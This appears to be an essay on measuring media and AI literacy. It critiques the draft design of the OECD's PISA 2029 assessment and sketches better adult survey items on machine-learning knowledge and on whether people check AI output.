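The test is part of PISA, the OECD's survey of what 15-year-olds can do in reading, mathematics and science. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that media and artificial intelligence literacy will be the additional "innovative domain" in 2029. ACER, the Australian Council for Educational Research, will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. According to the OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy*, the test aims to find out whether young people have had opportunities to learn to engage critically with digital and AI tools. Because that is a question about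 school systems, the test needs accurate averages but doesn't need an accurate score for each student.

*Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of the design. Students will answer short questions, some of them multiple choice, and work through longer tasks in a simulated computer environment. The draft gives a good reason for including both, which is that the option students pick in an abstract situation may not match what they would do. In one of the short examples, students say whether they would share certain photos or messages. A question like that can still be a self-report of intentions even if it has a scoring key.

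In the sample long task, the student plays a journalist whose manager sends a news story through a chat tool and asks whether it is true. The student opens the story, searches in a simulated browser, reads some of the results and looks into who wrote them. The student then reports whether the story is accurate, partially accurate or inaccurate, with links to the sources and the relevant information. Scorers can use the sequence of actions as well as the final answer, so they could distinguish a student who compared three sources from one who guessed correctly.

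But this student is checking because the manager asked. The draft lists the expected actions beside the manager's message, and students learn that the newspaper's reputation depends on their answer. The task can therefore measure how well students check when told to, but not whether they would check a chatbot's answer at home. To get closer to measuring a habit, the test designers could give students another job, such as writing a caption, and include a doubtful AI answer without mentioning verification.

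A simulated task doesn't by itself make countries' results comparable, either. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues expect unfamiliar tools to make tasks harder, so students who rarely use a desktop browser might lose marks for reasons unrelated to judging sources. The designers will have to check for this effect, much as Hornberger and colleagues checked their test items for country bias.

The OECD also plans to keep questionnaires alongside the test. The draft suggests asking students about their attitudes to AI, their media habits and how much they have learned about AI at school. Students are the obvious people to ask about their own attitudes. The OECD will revise the draft before the assessment.

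### Rewriting the two statements

Most researchers can't build a simulated browser, but they can improve on the survey items "I know what machine learning is" and "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear". The version below is a sketch for an anonymous survey meant to describe a group of adults. Researchers would have to test it before relying on it.

Three questions replace respondents' own claim to know what machine learning is. Each includes an "I don't know" option, and the correct answers are in italics.

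| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| A company uses machine learning to build a spam filter. What does the filter learn from? | Rules that programmers write for each kind of spam; *emails already marked as spam or not spam*; the senders' passwords; a dictionary of honest words |
| Why do the developers also test it on emails it has not learned from? | To make it run faster; to teach it good grammar; *to see how well it sorts new emails*; to delete the old emails safely |
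| A filter has learned only from English emails. What will probably happen when it sorts Polish ones? | *It will make more mistakes*; it will work equally well, because spam is the same everywhere; it will translate them first; it will learn Polish from the dictionary |

Respondents then mark which of four terms they have met in connection with AI: "training data", "supervised learning", "overfitting" and "neural ballast". The last is invented. Suppose 60 percent of the group claim to know "supervised learning" and 20 percent claim to know "neural ballast". If people who don't know a real term claim it as often as they claim the invented one, the share who have really met "supervised learning" is

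(0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

The assumption is generous because "supervised learning" is easier to mistake for something familiar than "neural ballast" is, so the true share may be below 50 percent.

To replace the statement about checking, the survey asks about one occasion:

1. When did you last use something that an AI tool told you or made for you? (Today, in the past week, longer ago, never)
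2. What did you use it for? (A few words)
3. If it had contained a serious mistake that you missed, what would probably have happened? (Nothing much; some lost time; a loss of money or an embarrassment; harm to someone's health, job or rights)
4. What did you check before you used it? (Nothing; the facts; the calculations or code; the sources; only the wording)
5. How did you check? (I didn't; I reread it; I compared it with what I knew; I opened a source it cited; I looked elsewhere; I ran or tested it; I asked somebody)

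People can mark several answers to the last two questions. "Nothing" and "I didn't" come first so that they look like ordinary answers. The question about consequences matters because not checking a birthday message isn't a failing. For the same reason, researchers shouldn't add up the answers into one checking score, as an invented example of two companies shows. Here "checked" means doing more than rereading the answer.

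| | Risky answers checked | Harmless answers checked | All answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 of 100 | 40 of 300 | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Company B | 15 of 100 | 105 of 300 | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The companies have the same overall rate, but Company B has a serious problem. The average response to "I often check AI content" might well have been the same at both.

The new version should take about three minutes, compared with 22 seconds for the two original statements. The estimate for the original statements assumes 11 seconds each, about the rate at which people answered SNAIL. Hornberger and colleagues' ten-question test takes just under five minutes, so the new version's three multiple-choice questions should take about a minute and a half. The rest of the estimate allows 15 seconds for the list of terms and 15 for each of the five questions about the last occasion. For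 1,000 respondents, the new version would take about 50 hours of their time instead of six. Researchers also have to read the short descriptions and keep the questions and the invented term up to date.

The results would still be too rough to judge any one person. Someone who guesses on three four-option questions has a 16 percent chance of getting at least two right. A person who checks 80 percent of risky answers has a 20 percent chance of having skipped the latest one. To describe individuals, researchers would need a longer test and reports on many occasions, collected over several weeks.

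The result is also imprecise for small groups. In a company with 40 employees, perhaps ten would describe a risky answer. If eight of them had checked it, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points. Each person also counts once, however many AI answers they use, so the result is the share of people who checked on their latest occasion, not the share of all AI answers that somebody checked.

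The questions about the last occasion are still self-reports. Respondents can forget what they did, choose a more flattering occasion or mark "I opened a source it cited" after glancing at the page. People who read an AI summary above their search results may not count that as using AI. Researchers could compare the answers of a few dozen volunteers with browser logs they agree to share.

Researchers who also want to know how confident people are can keep the item "I know what machine learning is" and ask it before the knowledge questions, so that a hard question doesn't lower the rating. The item adds 11 seconds and lets them see how many of the people who strongly agree with it choose the marked emails.
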